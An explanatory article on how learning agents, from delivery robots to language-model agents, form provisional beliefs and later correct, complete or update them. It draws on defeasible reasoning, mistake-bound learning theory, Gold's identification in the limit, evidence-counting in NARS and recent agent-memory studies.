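# How learning agents acquire provisional and mistaken information and correct it later

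## What it means to learn something provisional and correct it later

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and uses what it has learned to choose later actions. Examples include warehouse robots and programs built around language models that book travel or repair software. An agent rarely has all the facts when it has to act, so it relies on what it has seen so far and guesses the rest. Some of those guesses are wrong, and whether the agent can correct them from later experience depends on how its designers built it.

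A belief here is anything an agent has learned and acts on as if it were true. It may be a sentence in a database, a number such as the expected time to cross a corridor, or a pattern in the connection strengths of a neural network. Calling it a belief doesn't imply that the agent is conscious. A belief is provisional if the agent uses it now but is designed to revise it when later evidence calls for a change. An agent can be nearly certain of a provisional belief and act on it without hesitation.

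### The robot and the east door

A robot delivering parcels in an office building pushes the east door once. The door does not move, so the robot records "the east door is locked". It still has a parcel for the east wing, so it works out a longer route by the west stairs and stores that as well. In fact the door sticks, and it opens with a harder push.

The robot correctly observed that the door stayed shut when it pushed, but its explanation, that the door was locked, is false. The west route is a derived belief, meaning a belief, plan, summary or value estimate that an agent has worked out from other beliefs. The parcels still arrive by this route, and nothing on the west stairs will show the robot that it is there for a bad reason. Because it takes the west stairs, the robot also stops pushing the east door, which is the one test that would expose the mistake. *Memory for Autonomous LLM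 Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, describes the same loop in general terms. An agent's decisions determine what goes into its memory, the memory shapes later decisions, and one bad entry can pollute the memory for many steps.

### Completion, correction and update

Correction means replacing a belief that was already wrong when the agent learned it. Suppose a robot concludes from one failed push that the east door is locked, then sees a caretaker lean on the door and walk through. It corrects its record to say that the door sticks. Because the door was never locked, the robot also has reason to reconsider everything it inferred from that belief, including its west route and perhaps its note that deliveries to the east wing take twelve minutes. Its method is suspect too, since a single failed push may have led it to wrongly record other doors as locked.

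Completion means adding a detail, condition or exception to a belief that was correct but incomplete. Some weeks later, the robot finds that the east door sticks only in wet weather. It keeps the belief and adds this condition. Most of what it inferred from the belief still holds, but it should recheck its plans for dry days, when a hard push could swing the door into somebody.

An update replaces a belief that was right when the agent learned it but became outdated because the world changed. Suppose a delivery robot has learned that the east door sticks, and a carpenter planes the door on Friday. The belief was true until then, so the robot's log of slow deliveries on Tuesday remains accurate, and the robot has no reason to distrust its methods. It needs to revise only its conclusions about the present and the future.

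A single observation may not show whether the robot's earlier belief was wrong or has become outdated. If the robot finds the east door unlocked, the door may never have been locked, or someone may have unlocked it at nine o'clock. Logicians who study belief change make the same distinction, though they usually call correction "revision", and they have shown that it affects which conclusions follow. Suppose a garbled message tells the robot only that the east door or the north door is open, and the robot then learns that the east door is shut. If both reports describe the same moment, the north door must be open. If the second report means that someone has just shut the east door, the robot can conclude nothing about the north door, because the east door may have been the open one.

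The wording of the original record also matters. If the robot had written "the east door did not open to a light push", the later discovery would have added to a true belief, and nothing would have needed correcting.

Writers on machine learning often use "update" for all of this. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, groups revising, merging, deleting and gradual decay under "update and forgetting". Researchers who train neural networks also call every small change to a network an update. "Adjustment" is a safer word for a single learning step because it leaves "update" for cases where the world has changed.

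### Where the idea comes from

It is reasonable to infer "the door is locked" from "the door did not move", but the inference does not guarantee its conclusion. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of a wall that looks grey. An observer can reasonably conclude that it is grey, but it may be white and dimly lit, and further evidence could force the observer to withdraw the conclusion. In defeasible reasoning, one can give up the conclusion and keep all the premises, which is impossible in a deductive argument. The robot can therefore drop "locked" and keep its record of the failed push.

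Pollock calls information that overturns such a conclusion a defeater, and he distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If the robot sees the caretaker walk through the door, it can replace its belief that the door is locked with the belief that it is unlocked. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true. If the robot learns that its arm was running at half power that morning, the failed push no longer counts as evidence of a lock, so the robot should drop its belief without concluding that the door is unlocked.

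The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces this kind of reasoning to Aristotle, who noted that practical life relies on generalisations that hold only for the most part. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the term "defeasible" in the late 1940s. He pointed out that judges rule on incomplete facts, and that exceptional circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the standard definition of a contract is met. Around 1980, artificial intelligence researchers independently reached the same idea under the name nonmonotonic logic, in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

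Pollock also built an agent on these principles. *OSCAR*, his account of that program, starts from the observation that any agent in the real world is ignorant of most matters of fact and has to form beliefs anyway. He concludes that an agent such as the robot should drop a plan when it gives up a belief the plan depends on. Because planning takes a lot of computation, he suggests keeping track of where each belief entered the plan so that the agent can repair it instead of starting over. He also argues that an agent may have to change its mind without learning anything new, because it has thought further. The robot might already hold a badge record of a visitor who came in by the east door that morning, and not yet have worked out what it implies.

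In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, a definition that dates back to his dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995). His assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources has three parts. The system is finite, so it cannot store or compute everything. It works in real time, so tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value as they get later. It is also open, so it may meet any content, including experience that conflicts with what it believes. New information may therefore challenge any belief the system has.

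In Wang's account, a mistake does not prove that a system is badly designed. He judges an adaptation by the experience the system had at the time, not by what happens later, so a robot that had encountered many locked doors and no stuck ones might have been justified in concluding that a stuck door was locked. He also concedes that a system with fixed responses is usually simpler and more efficient in a world that hardly changes, and that neither fixed responses nor openness to revision works in a completely unpredictable one.

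*Cumulative Learning* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2019), which Wang also co-wrote, carries these ideas into a definition of learning. It describes a learner that keeps one unified body of knowledge and continually adds information from many contexts, whether or not the new agrees with the old. The paper lists fifteen dimensions on which such learners can differ (the text gives the total as fourteen), two of which are relevant here. "Old-new unification" means integrating new information with existing knowledge so that the whole becomes more coherent and economical. A robot without it could file "a person came through the east door" under people and "the east door is locked" under navigation, and keep both indefinitely. "Defeasibility" means replacing knowledge with something more correct, more useful or more detailed. This covers both correcting knowledge and completing it, but the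 definition does not specify how a learner should decide which to do.

The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment. Thórisson and colleagues offer two of their own systems as working examples, Wang's NARS and the Reykjavik system AERA, and claim only that these take some important steps towards the full ability.

### Where an agent holds what it has learned

How hard a correction is depends a good deal on where the belief sits. For agents built on language models, *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes three places: an external store, the context, and the weights. The context is the text a language model has before it while it works. The weights are the numerical connection strengths that training has set. Du writes the relation between them as a pair of equations:

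$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, and a reading operation $R$ retrieves what seems relevant from the store $M_t$. The model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, takes the input, the retrieved content and the current goals $g_t$, and produces an action $a_t$. A writing operation $U$ then revises the store using the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. For the robot, $M_t$ contains the sentence about the east door, and $R$ copies it into the context each time a parcel for the east wing comes in.

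An explicit store is the easiest of the three to correct, because an engineer or the agent itself can find the sentence, read it and delete it. Han and colleagues rate such stores strongest on provenance, the record of where a belief came from and what the agent derived it from, and on keeping logs of deletions. Still, *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) notes that such a store affects behaviour through retrieval and leaves the weights unchanged, so a corrected entry has no effect if the agent fails to retrieve it. Deleting "the east door is locked" also leaves in place a separate entry that reads "for the east wing, take the west stairs".

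Text in the context is just as readable, but space is more limited and the text lasts only as long as the session unless the agent copies it elsewhere. The usual way to correct something there is to add a line. The mistaken line stays unless some software removes it, so the model then works with both. In long sessions, many agents also condense older text into summaries to save space. Du warns that each round of summarising drops rare details. In Du's example, an instruction never to call a production database directly is given once on the first day and is gone by the third round. A correction that appears once, among many repetitions of the mistake, seems to be the same kind of rare detail.

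A fact stored in a neural network's weights may have no separate entry to find and correct. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) explains why. In the networks it describes, each item is a pattern of activity across many units, and each connection strength helps to store many patterns, so no memory has its own location. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change to its connections also raises its estimate that gorillas like onions, because the patterns for the two apes overlap. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, further changes confine the fact mostly to chimpanzees. Such a network generalises through this spread to similar cases, which is called interference when it is unwanted.

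Interference of this kind occurs in knowledge editing, when researchers change single facts in language models. In *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), an edit that changes Vladimir Mayakovsky's native language to French also makes the model give French for Vladimir Bukovsky, another native speaker of Russian. The models' first layer handled the two names almost identically, with a measured overlap above 0.95, where 1 means identical treatment. Larger models had less overlap between stored facts, but every layer of every model examined had some.

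Suppose engineers had trained the robot's network on its delivery logs until it avoided the east door. Training it further to use that door might also change how it behaves at the similar-looking north door. This would help if the north door also sticks, but it would introduce a new mistake if the north door really is locked. The same belief can also be stored in all three places at once, so removing it from one leaves it active in the others.

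This is one form of the stability-plasticity dilemma, the tension in all learning systems between keeping what is already sound (stability) and taking in new information (plasticity). *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013) presents a theory of how brains learn quickly in a changing world without erasing earlier memories. Artificial networks often fail to do this. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, training on something new wipes out earlier knowledge. The dilemma also arises in systems that learn without changing weights. A robot that rewrites its store after every contrary report will drop "the east door sticks" as soon as one passer-by tells it, wrongly, that the door is locked. If it instead needs twenty contrary observations before it changes anything, it will keep climbing the west stairs, where it is unlikely to collect even one.

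## Why an agent cannot wait until it is sure

A delivery robot that formed no beliefs until its evidence was complete would avoid mistaken ones, but it would also deliver nothing. Its sensors cover one stretch of corridor at a time, so most of the building is always out of view, and what it saw an hour ago may have changed since. Waiting is also a choice, and it leaves parcels undelivered while more arrive.

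Some evidence also appears only when the agent acts. A camera can show a robot that a door is shut, but the robot has to push the door, or watch somebody else push it, to find out whether it opens. An agent that waits for proof before acting may therefore never get it.

Learning theorists have studied idealised versions of this problem. They ask how many mistakes a learner must make if it has to answer every time, and whether it can ever know that it has made its last mistake.

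### Counting the unavoidable mistakes

In the late 1980s the computer scientist Nick Littlestone proposed a way of counting mistakes, which *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) presents as a game between a learner and an adversary. Both start with the same list of hypotheses. In each round the adversary picks a case, the learner predicts yes or no, and the adversary reveals the correct answer. The adversary can choose its answers as it goes, provided at least one hypothesis on the list fits all of them.

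Suppose the cases are three doors, A, B and C, and each is either locked or open. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses. A learner using the halving algorithm makes the prediction implied by most of the remaining hypotheses, then deletes every hypothesis that the answer contradicts. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses implied it, so the learner deletes at least half of them. The first mistake leaves at most four hypotheses, the second at most two, and the third only the true one. With $N$ hypotheses, the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes.

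No other prediction method guarantees fewer than three mistakes here. The adversary asks about door A, waits for the prediction and announces the opposite. Four hypotheses still fit, and they differ on door B, so the adversary does the same with B and then with C. The learner has now made three mistakes, and one of the original eight hypotheses fits all the adversary's answers.

The Littlestone dimension generalises this argument to any list of hypotheses. The adversary's options form a tree in which each fork is a door and the two branches are "locked" and "open". The tree is valid only if every route from top to bottom agrees with some hypothesis on the list. The dimension is the number of forks along each route in the deepest valid tree whose routes all have the same length. For the three doors, it is three. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains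 that an adversary can force that many mistakes by always taking the branch the learner did not predict.

Littlestone also showed that a learner can always limit its mistakes to that number. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) restates his theorem and the method behind it, the Standard Optimal Algorithm. For each possible answer, the learner calculates the dimension of the hypotheses that would remain if that answer were correct, and it predicts the answer with the larger dimension. The two remaining sets cannot both have the original dimension, because their trees would then join into a deeper one. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

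Known structure can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. If the learner knows that exactly one door in the building is open, it can predict "locked" every time and make only one mistake, however many doors there are. Predicting by coin toss also helps if the adversary has to fix its answer before the toss. The expected number of mistakes on the three independent doors then falls to one and a half.

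Waiting for a clear case before guessing can lead to more mistakes than necessary. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) analyses learners that have to find an unknown interval, such as the hours during which a door is open. The natural learner waits for a first positive example, then closes in on both ends by repeated halving. For 50,847 of the problem sizes below 100,000, an adversary can force it to make one more mistake than the optimal learner would. One extra mistake is a small penalty, though, and opening hours are rarely set by an adversary. On random sequences, the optimal learner constructed in the paper makes more mistakes on average than the natural one.

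These bounds depend on two generous assumptions, that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the learner hears the correct answer after every round, whatever it predicted. A robot that predicts "locked" and walks away never finds out whether it was right, so it can go on making mistakes indefinitely without eliminating any hypotheses.

### Being right without knowing it

In the three-door game, the learner can tell when it has finished because only one hypothesis is left. A learner with infinitely many hypotheses may never reach that point. E. Mark Gold's 1967 model of learning, identification in the limit, covers such cases. Carlucci and Case describe it informally in *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning*. The learner receives the members of an unknown set one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions. Every member eventually appears, but nobody tells the learner what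 lies outside the set. After each item, the learner states a hypothesis. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its hypotheses are correct.

An imaginary robot hears only about doors that have opened, in a building with no known limit to its number of doors. It always guesses that the doors reported so far are the only ones that will ever open. If the number of doors that open is finite, the guess becomes right on the day the last new one is reported, and stays right. The robot cannot tell that this day has passed, because tomorrow's report might name another door. Gold thought people were in this position with their own language: "A person does not know when he is speaking a language correctly". Carlucci and Case add that requiring a learner to know when it has succeeded would seriously limit what it could learn.

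An agent's first guess matters because some guesses are easier to refute than others. Gierasimczuk and Skafte give an abstract example of this in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge*, which can be restated in terms of a door. The door opens either only by day or by both day and night, and the agent receives reports only of openings. If the agent starts by guessing "only by day" and is wrong, a single report of an opening at night corrects it. But if it starts with "day and night" when the door opens only by day, no report will ever count against its guess. They therefore recommend starting with the hypothesis that fits the evidence most tightly. With a suitable initial ranking of the possibilities, and with true and complete information, two standard methods of belief revision can learn anything that any learner could.

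### Going back to an abandoned hypothesis

A learner in Gold's model can change its mind and later return to a hypothesis it had given up. Children do this when they learn English verbs. Many first say "caught", then pick up the regular ending and say "catched", and later return to "caught". Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped because performance drops and then recovers.

In *When Unlearning Helps*, Baliga, Case and colleagues (2006) asked whether some things can be learned only by abandoning a hypothesis and later returning to it. They compared a ban on U-shapes, which forbids the learner to return to a correct hypothesis after abandoning it, with a ban on all returns, including returns to wrong hypotheses. They call the second ban decisiveness. Two hypotheses count as the same if they describe the same set, even if they are worded differently. How much each ban limits what can be learned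 depends on the criterion for success, as the table shows. The table includes vacillatory learning, an intermediate criterion that Carlucci and Case discuss.

| Criterion of success | Ban on leaving a correct hypothesis and returning | Ban on returning to any abandoned hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory: the learner settles on one correct description | No loss of learning power | Loss |
| Vacillatory: it ends up alternating among at most *b* correct descriptions, with *b* at least 2 | Loss: only what explanatory learners can learn remains | Loss |
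| Behaviourally correct: from some point every description is correct, but the wording may change for ever | Loss | Loss |

In the explanatory row, banning U-shapes does not reduce what can be learned, but banning all returns does. In the proof by Baliga and colleagues, the learner avoids abandoning a correct hypothesis by falling back, whenever it is unsettled, on a placeholder, the set of all numbers. They apply this construction to families of sets in which the placeholder is never the right answer, so returning to it does not count as a U-shape. A ban on all returns prevents the learner from reusing the placeholder. Allowing one return to each abandoned hypothesis is enough to restore full explanatory learning power. Baliga and colleagues also note exceptions where even a complete ban is harmless, such as explanatory learning of any learnable family that includes the set of all numbers.

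The vacillatory result has a short proof. If a learner never produces a wrong description after a correct one, a second learner can copy each new description it produces and ignore repetitions. Once the first learner produces a correct description, only finitely many new ones can follow, all of them correct, so the second learner eventually settles on a correct description. Anything learnable by vacillation without U-shapes can therefore also be learned by settling on a single description.

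Other work identifies when a learner needs to return to hypotheses it has abandoned. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (2014) surveys results showing that in explanatory learning, the learner never needs to change even the wording of a correct hypothesis. Carlucci and co-authors found that learners must sometimes go back to wrong hypotheses to learn everything learnable under the explanatory and behaviourally correct criteria, although learners whose hypotheses always fit the data so far can manage without any returns. Carlucci and Case report that a learner which remembers only its latest hypothesis and the current item needs no U-shapes, in which a learner abandons a correct hypothesis and later returns to it. But if U-shapes are forbidden, no fixed number of memory states is enough for some tasks that a learner could otherwise manage with three.

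These results don't settle whether children need their detour, since nobody knows which criterion describes human learning. For engineers, they are a reason to avoid programming an agent never to readopt a belief it has rejected. That tempting rule bans all returns, which reduces what the agent can learn under every criterion in the table.

### Mistakes in unfamiliar games

Gold's learners have unlimited time and receive only true information. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) studied learners with neither advantage. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games on coloured grids, where players get no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal by acting. They collected 144 trajectories, or complete records of a game, from 64 people who thought aloud as they played, and compared them with 250 published trajectories from language models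 on the same 25 games. In 150 of the model trajectories, the model worked inside a harness, which is software that supplies memory, planning or other support.

Liu and colleagues counted a mistake only when a player accepted a conclusion that conflicted with the game's rules, so tentative guesses did not qualify. People accepted 15 such conclusions and later corrected 11. In one game, a participant believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, but then found that clicking its white end was enough and took back the earlier explanation. In 119 successful trajectories from three harnesses, the models accepted 593 wrong conclusions and corrected 451.

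These counts overstate how well learners recover because they include only completed games. The human figures exclude people who gave up or ran out of the hour allowed for each game, and players who never noticed their mistake would probably be in that group. Even in the completed games, 4 human and 142 model errors had no observed correction, so a player may be able to win while still holding a false belief about the rules.

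The totals of 15 and 593 do not show that the models were wrong forty times as often as people. The models wrote their conclusions down in notes and code, where a wrong claim is easy to spot, while people left much unsaid. People also said 79 times that they did not understand a rule, without offering an explanation, compared with 29 times for the successful models. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the labelling, and the accuracy checks that Liu and colleagues report do not cover the labels for errors and corrections.

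People were more willing than models to leave details open. Half of the human trajectories (72 of 144) contained at least one coarse description of a rule, compared with 14.3% of the successful model trajectories (17 of 119). One participant noticed that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it moved. A model playing the same game recorded the row coordinates of a patrolling enemy and the length of its round trip. An agent with a coarse belief may only need to add detail later, rather than correct a precise belief that was slightly wrong. The comparison cannot show that coarse descriptions help, because both groups had finished their games.

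Only 9.1% of people's actions and 11.9% of the successful models' actions served solely to gather information. With another 28.4% and 30.5%, respectively, players pursued a goal and gathered information at once. In these games, players did most of their learning while they were already trying to win.

### Would an ideal Bayesian suspend judgement?

The probabilities on which a Bayesian agent acts are themselves provisional beliefs. Such an agent can update the probability of every hypothesis as evidence arrives, without ever concluding that a door is locked. This preserves more information than simply recording the door as locked. But the agent still has to choose a route, and if it considers the door more likely to be locked than not, it may take the same detour as an agent that had concluded the door was locked, and miss the same evidence.

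Keeping all the probabilities also takes a lot of computation. Forty doors that may each be locked or open have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. If the doors are independent, the agent can store forty separate numbers instead. If master keys, a timetable and the weather each affect several doors at once, the agent needs some other regularity to reduce the computation. The halving algorithm also has to keep track of the remaining possibilities, though without assigning them probabilities, and it too runs efficiently only in certain structured cases.

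A faster computer does not help if the true hypothesis is missing from the agent's list. Suppose the agent considers only "locked" and "unlocked", starts with even odds, and assumes that an unlocked door resists a light push one time in twenty. The door is actually unlocked but stuck. After one failed push, the agent gives "locked" a probability of 95%, and after a second, 99.8%. The agent is applying Bayes' rule correctly, but each failed push makes it more confident of something false. When a hard push finally opens the door, the agent becomes certain that it is unlocked and wrongly expects light pushes to usually work.

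The agent could reserve some probability for "something else". To adjust that probability, it would have to estimate how likely a failed push is under "something else", and it has no basis for doing so. Gierasimczuk and Skafte likewise assume that the true world is among those the agent considers. In conditioning, one of the two revision methods they study, the agent deletes every world that conflicts with an observation. A single false report can therefore delete the true world, and conditioning cannot restore it. Their other method, lexicographic revision, moves conflicting worlds down the ranking but keeps them.

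Agents in realistic settings can be expected to lack some hypotheses. Liu and colleagues cite Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" that an environment can be far too complex for an agent's memory and computation. Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources leads to the same conclusion. An agent therefore needs a way to add hypotheses, which it cannot do just by suspending judgement among the ones it already has.

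### When to look first

An agent that cannot wait for certainty should still sometimes check before it acts. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, examined 60 failed attempts by an agent built on the language model GPT-5-mini. Of these, 30 came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 30 from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. In 8 of the ALFWorld failures and 11 of the AppWorld failures, the agent had acted before gathering the facts it needed. In one case, a user asked it to delete a payment card across applications. It deleted the card in one app and never checked whether the others stored one.

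Gathering more information would not have prevented every failure. In 20 of the ALFWorld cases and 10 of the AppWorld cases, the agent overlooked the necessary fact even though it was already in its context. The sample is also biased in the opposite direction from the one in the ARC-AGI-3 study. All 60 attempts failed, so the sample cannot show how often the agent acted on an unchecked assumption and still succeeded.

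Jiang and colleagues' remedy, ACCORD, adds a second agent that steps in before every action that would change something, such as placing an order. The second agent rereads the record so far, looks up missing facts without changing anything, and approves or blocks the action. On AppWorld's standard tests, the share of tasks completed rose from 63.7% to 78.0%, and on the harder tests from 42.0% to 62.6%. With a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the gain on the harder tests was smaller, from 73.4% to 84.2%. ACCORD requires extra lookups and model calls before each such action.

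The timing of the check mattered. When Jiang and colleagues only instructed the agent to survey its surroundings at the start, completion on the standard tests fell from 63.7% to 61.9%. They suggest that an early survey misses facts whose relevance becomes clear only later, and that other facts get buried under the steps in between. Having the agent refine its proposed actions without collecting new evidence also lowered the score, to 60.1%. Thinking longer without gathering evidence may just make an agent more confident in its assumptions.

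Decision theory offers a test for whether a check is worth making. The value of information is the expected result of choosing after the check, minus the expected result of choosing now:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $U(a)$ is how well it turns out, and $o$ is what the check might reveal. The agent should check first if this value exceeds the loss from checking, including any loss from delay.

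Suppose a robot can make a delivery through a door in 4 minutes if the door is open, but needs 15 minutes if it is locked, because it then has to turn back. A detour always takes 10 minutes. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the door is locked, trying it takes 10.6 minutes on average, so the detour is slightly better. If the robot knew in advance whether the door was locked, it would use the door 40% of the time and the detour otherwise, for an average of 7.6 minutes. Knowing would therefore save 2.4 minutes on average, so calling the caretaker to find out is worthwhile if the call takes one minute but not if it takes three.

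The check is useless if every possible answer would lead to the same action. It matters most when a mistake would be expensive or impossible to undo, so ACCORD checks before orders and deletions but lets the agent read freely.

The calculation also has a weakness, because it uses the agent's own probabilities. If the robot is 95% sure that the door is locked, the same information is worth only 0.3 minutes, and a one-minute call no longer seems worthwhile. A robot that is confidently wrong will therefore skip the check that would correct it. Counting future trips reduces the problem. If the robot expects to make the delivery twenty times and the door's state will not change, the answer is worth 6 minutes in total, so the call is worthwhile even though the robot is nearly certain.

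## Recording what may be incomplete or wrong

A robot that has pushed the east door once can store the result as a bare statement ("the east door is locked"), the statement with a count of the evidence, a probability, or several rival explanations. The choice limits later corrections, because the robot can reconsider only what it has stored.

### Bare statements

A bare statement takes the least space and works well for facts that the agent can cheaply look up again.

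However, the statement looks the same after one failed push as after a hundred. If someone later reports that the door opened, the robot cannot weigh the report against its earlier evidence, so it can only keep the old statement or replace it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, argue that most memory systems for language-model agents have this weakness. In their example, an agent's calls to an online service time out a few times, perhaps only because the service limits how often anyone can call it. The agent stores "the service failed" and stops using it. Even if the entry is later corrected to "the service works", the next timeout changes it back.

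### Counting the evidence

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) attaches two numbers to each statement, a frequency $f$ and a confidence $c$. If $w^+$ is the amount of evidence for the statement and $w$ is the total amount of evidence for and against it, then

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. Confidence depends only on how much evidence there is. The constant $k$ sets how fast confidence grows as evidence accumulates. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) calls $k$ an experience parameter. With $k = 1$, one observation gives a confidence of 0.5.

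When independent evidence arrives, the system adds the amounts and recalculates both numbers:

$$w^+ = w^+_1 + w^+_2, \qquad w = w_1 + w_2$$

A system that has stored only $f$ and $c$ can recover the total, since $w = kc/(1-c)$. For the statement "the east door is locked", with $k = 1$, one failed push followed by three openings gives these values:

| Observations so far | $w^+$ | $w$ | $f$ | $c$ | Expectation |
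|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failed push | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| and one opening | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| and two openings | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| and three openings | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The final confidence of 0.8 means that the robot has four observations, not that it is 80% sure the door is locked. The frequency shows that three of the four observations count against "locked". Confidence rises even when the evidence conflicts, but it never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change the belief.

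The robot needs a single number to choose an action. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a language for programming NARS agents, describes a system that uses an "expectation" for this. The expectation is usually calculated in NARS as $c(f - \tfrac{1}{2}) + \tfrac{1}{2}$, which pulls the frequency towards one half when there is little evidence. After one failed push the expectation is 0.75, so the robot treats "locked" as likely but not certain.

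Storing two numbers takes almost no memory, but counts leave out the circumstances. If the door opened on fifty dry days and stuck on fifty wet ones, the counts give a frequency of one half and don't show that the weather matters. Counts also adjust slowly when the world changes. If a carpenter planes the door after fifty failed pushes, the robot needs fifty successful ones just to make the two totals equal.

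Adding evidence is correct only if the evidence is independent. Suppose the robot reports its failed push to a shared log, ten other robots copy the entry, and each later tells the first robot that the door is locked. If the first robot counts every message, it has $w = 11$ and a confidence of 0.92, all from one push. It also counts the push again if it treats its own detour as a sign that the door is locked. To prevent this, the robot can store with each belief a list of identifiers for the original observations, and add two counts only if their lists do not overlap.

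### What a single probability hides

A robot may record a 0.5 probability that a door will open because it has never tried the door, or because it has tried a hundred times and got through on fifty of them. NARS distinguishes these cases with a confidence value, which is 0 for the untried door and 0.99 for the other. The robot would learn a lot from pushing the untried door once. It would learn very little from pushing the other door again, and would do better to look for a condition, such as wet weather, that predicts whether it will open.

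Wang makes the same point with larger numbers in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013, first published in 1994). Six successes in 10 trials and 600 in 1,000 both give a frequency of 0.6. One more trial changes the first frequency to either 0.55 or 0.64, while the second still rounds to 0.60.

In *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013, first published in 1993), Wang argues that a system holding only a probability distribution cannot, in general, revise its beliefs. If two bodies of evidence suggest different probabilities for the same claim, the right combination depends on how large each body is and whether they overlap, which the probabilities alone do not show. If one body contains the other, for example, the system should use the probability from the larger one. He also notes that Bayes' rule cannot change a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whatever the system learns later.

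A Bayesian can answer the first objection well by keeping a distribution over how often the door opens instead of a single probability. The standard choice is the beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of successes and failures. If both start at 1, its average after $w^+$ successes in $w$ trials is $(w^+ + 1)/(w + 2)$, which equals the NARS expectation with $k = 2$. Wang's objection therefore applies to storing one number per claim, and he lists "higher-order probability" among the approaches that store more. Keeping a distribution adds little work unless the agent also has to track how many facts depend on one another.

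In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use beta distributions to represent how reliable a language-model agent's stored lessons from earlier tasks are. They object to ranking lessons by success rate alone, because a lesson that worked in its only attempt would rank above one that worked 97 times in 100. If both parameters of the beta distribution start at 1, the first lesson has an average of 0.67 and the second 0.96. The first lesson's distribution is also much wider because it has barely been tested.

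Their system, BEAM, predicts the two parameters with a small trained model rather than simply counting successes. The model takes both the current task and a stored lesson as input, so the same lesson can rate highly for one task and poorly for another. For example, a recursive search strategy may work on small programming problems but run out of memory on large ones. BEAM then draws a random value from each lesson's distribution and uses the lessons with the highest draws. Draws for lessons with little evidence vary widely, so the agent sometimes tries those lessons and learns more about them.

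After the task, BEAM estimates how much each lesson contributed by running the task again without that lesson. If the agent used five lessons, this takes five extra runs. Xu and colleagues report consistent gains over other methods on reasoning and coding benchmarks.

BEAM's numbers measure how useful a lesson is, and a useful lesson may be false. "Take the west stairs because the east door is locked" would score well as long as the detour works, even if the east door is unlocked.

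### Keeping rival explanations

Counting the evidence for each explanation does not help if the record omits the true one. A robot that records that a door may be locked or stuck has a reason to try pushing harder.

Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, keeps rival conclusions as separate entries. A language model reads each observation, lists the conclusions it supports, and estimates how strongly it supports them. Each new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. If a later observation supports the same conclusion with strength $\Delta$, its score $p$ becomes

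$$p' = \min\big(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\big)$$

BeliefMem caps each conclusion's score at 0.99, so no conclusion becomes certain. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the score drops to 0.25 and BeliefMem archives the old value. When the agent consults its memory, it sees up to four rival conclusions with their scores. These scores need not add up to 1, and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

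The drop to 0.25 gives the latest observation a lot of influence. Suppose the east door opens three times, each time supporting "unlocked" with strength 0.7. The score for "unlocked" rises from 0.7 to 0.91 and then to 0.97, while an older entry for "locked" stays at 0.25. If one push then fails and supports "locked" with strength 0.7, "locked" rises to 0.78 and "unlocked" falls to 0.25. The same failed push would raise the NARS frequency for "locked" only from 0.25 to 0.4. BeliefMem still shows the agent both conclusions, but one observation can reverse their ranking, much as it can reverse a bare statement.

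The merging formula also does not reflect proportions. It is a special case of Dempster's rule, a method of combining evidence. Wang's 1994 paper shows that repeated use of that rule usually drives belief to 0 or 1, so a claim that holds 51% of the time can look the same as one that holds 99% of the time.

Even so, BeliefMem did well on two benchmarks. LoCoMo contains questions about conversations of up to 35 sessions and scores answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. With the language model GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem scored 42.4 out of 100. The best competing system, Mem0, scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it, although its developers had reported 41.0. With GPT-4o, the scores were 42.9 and 39.7.

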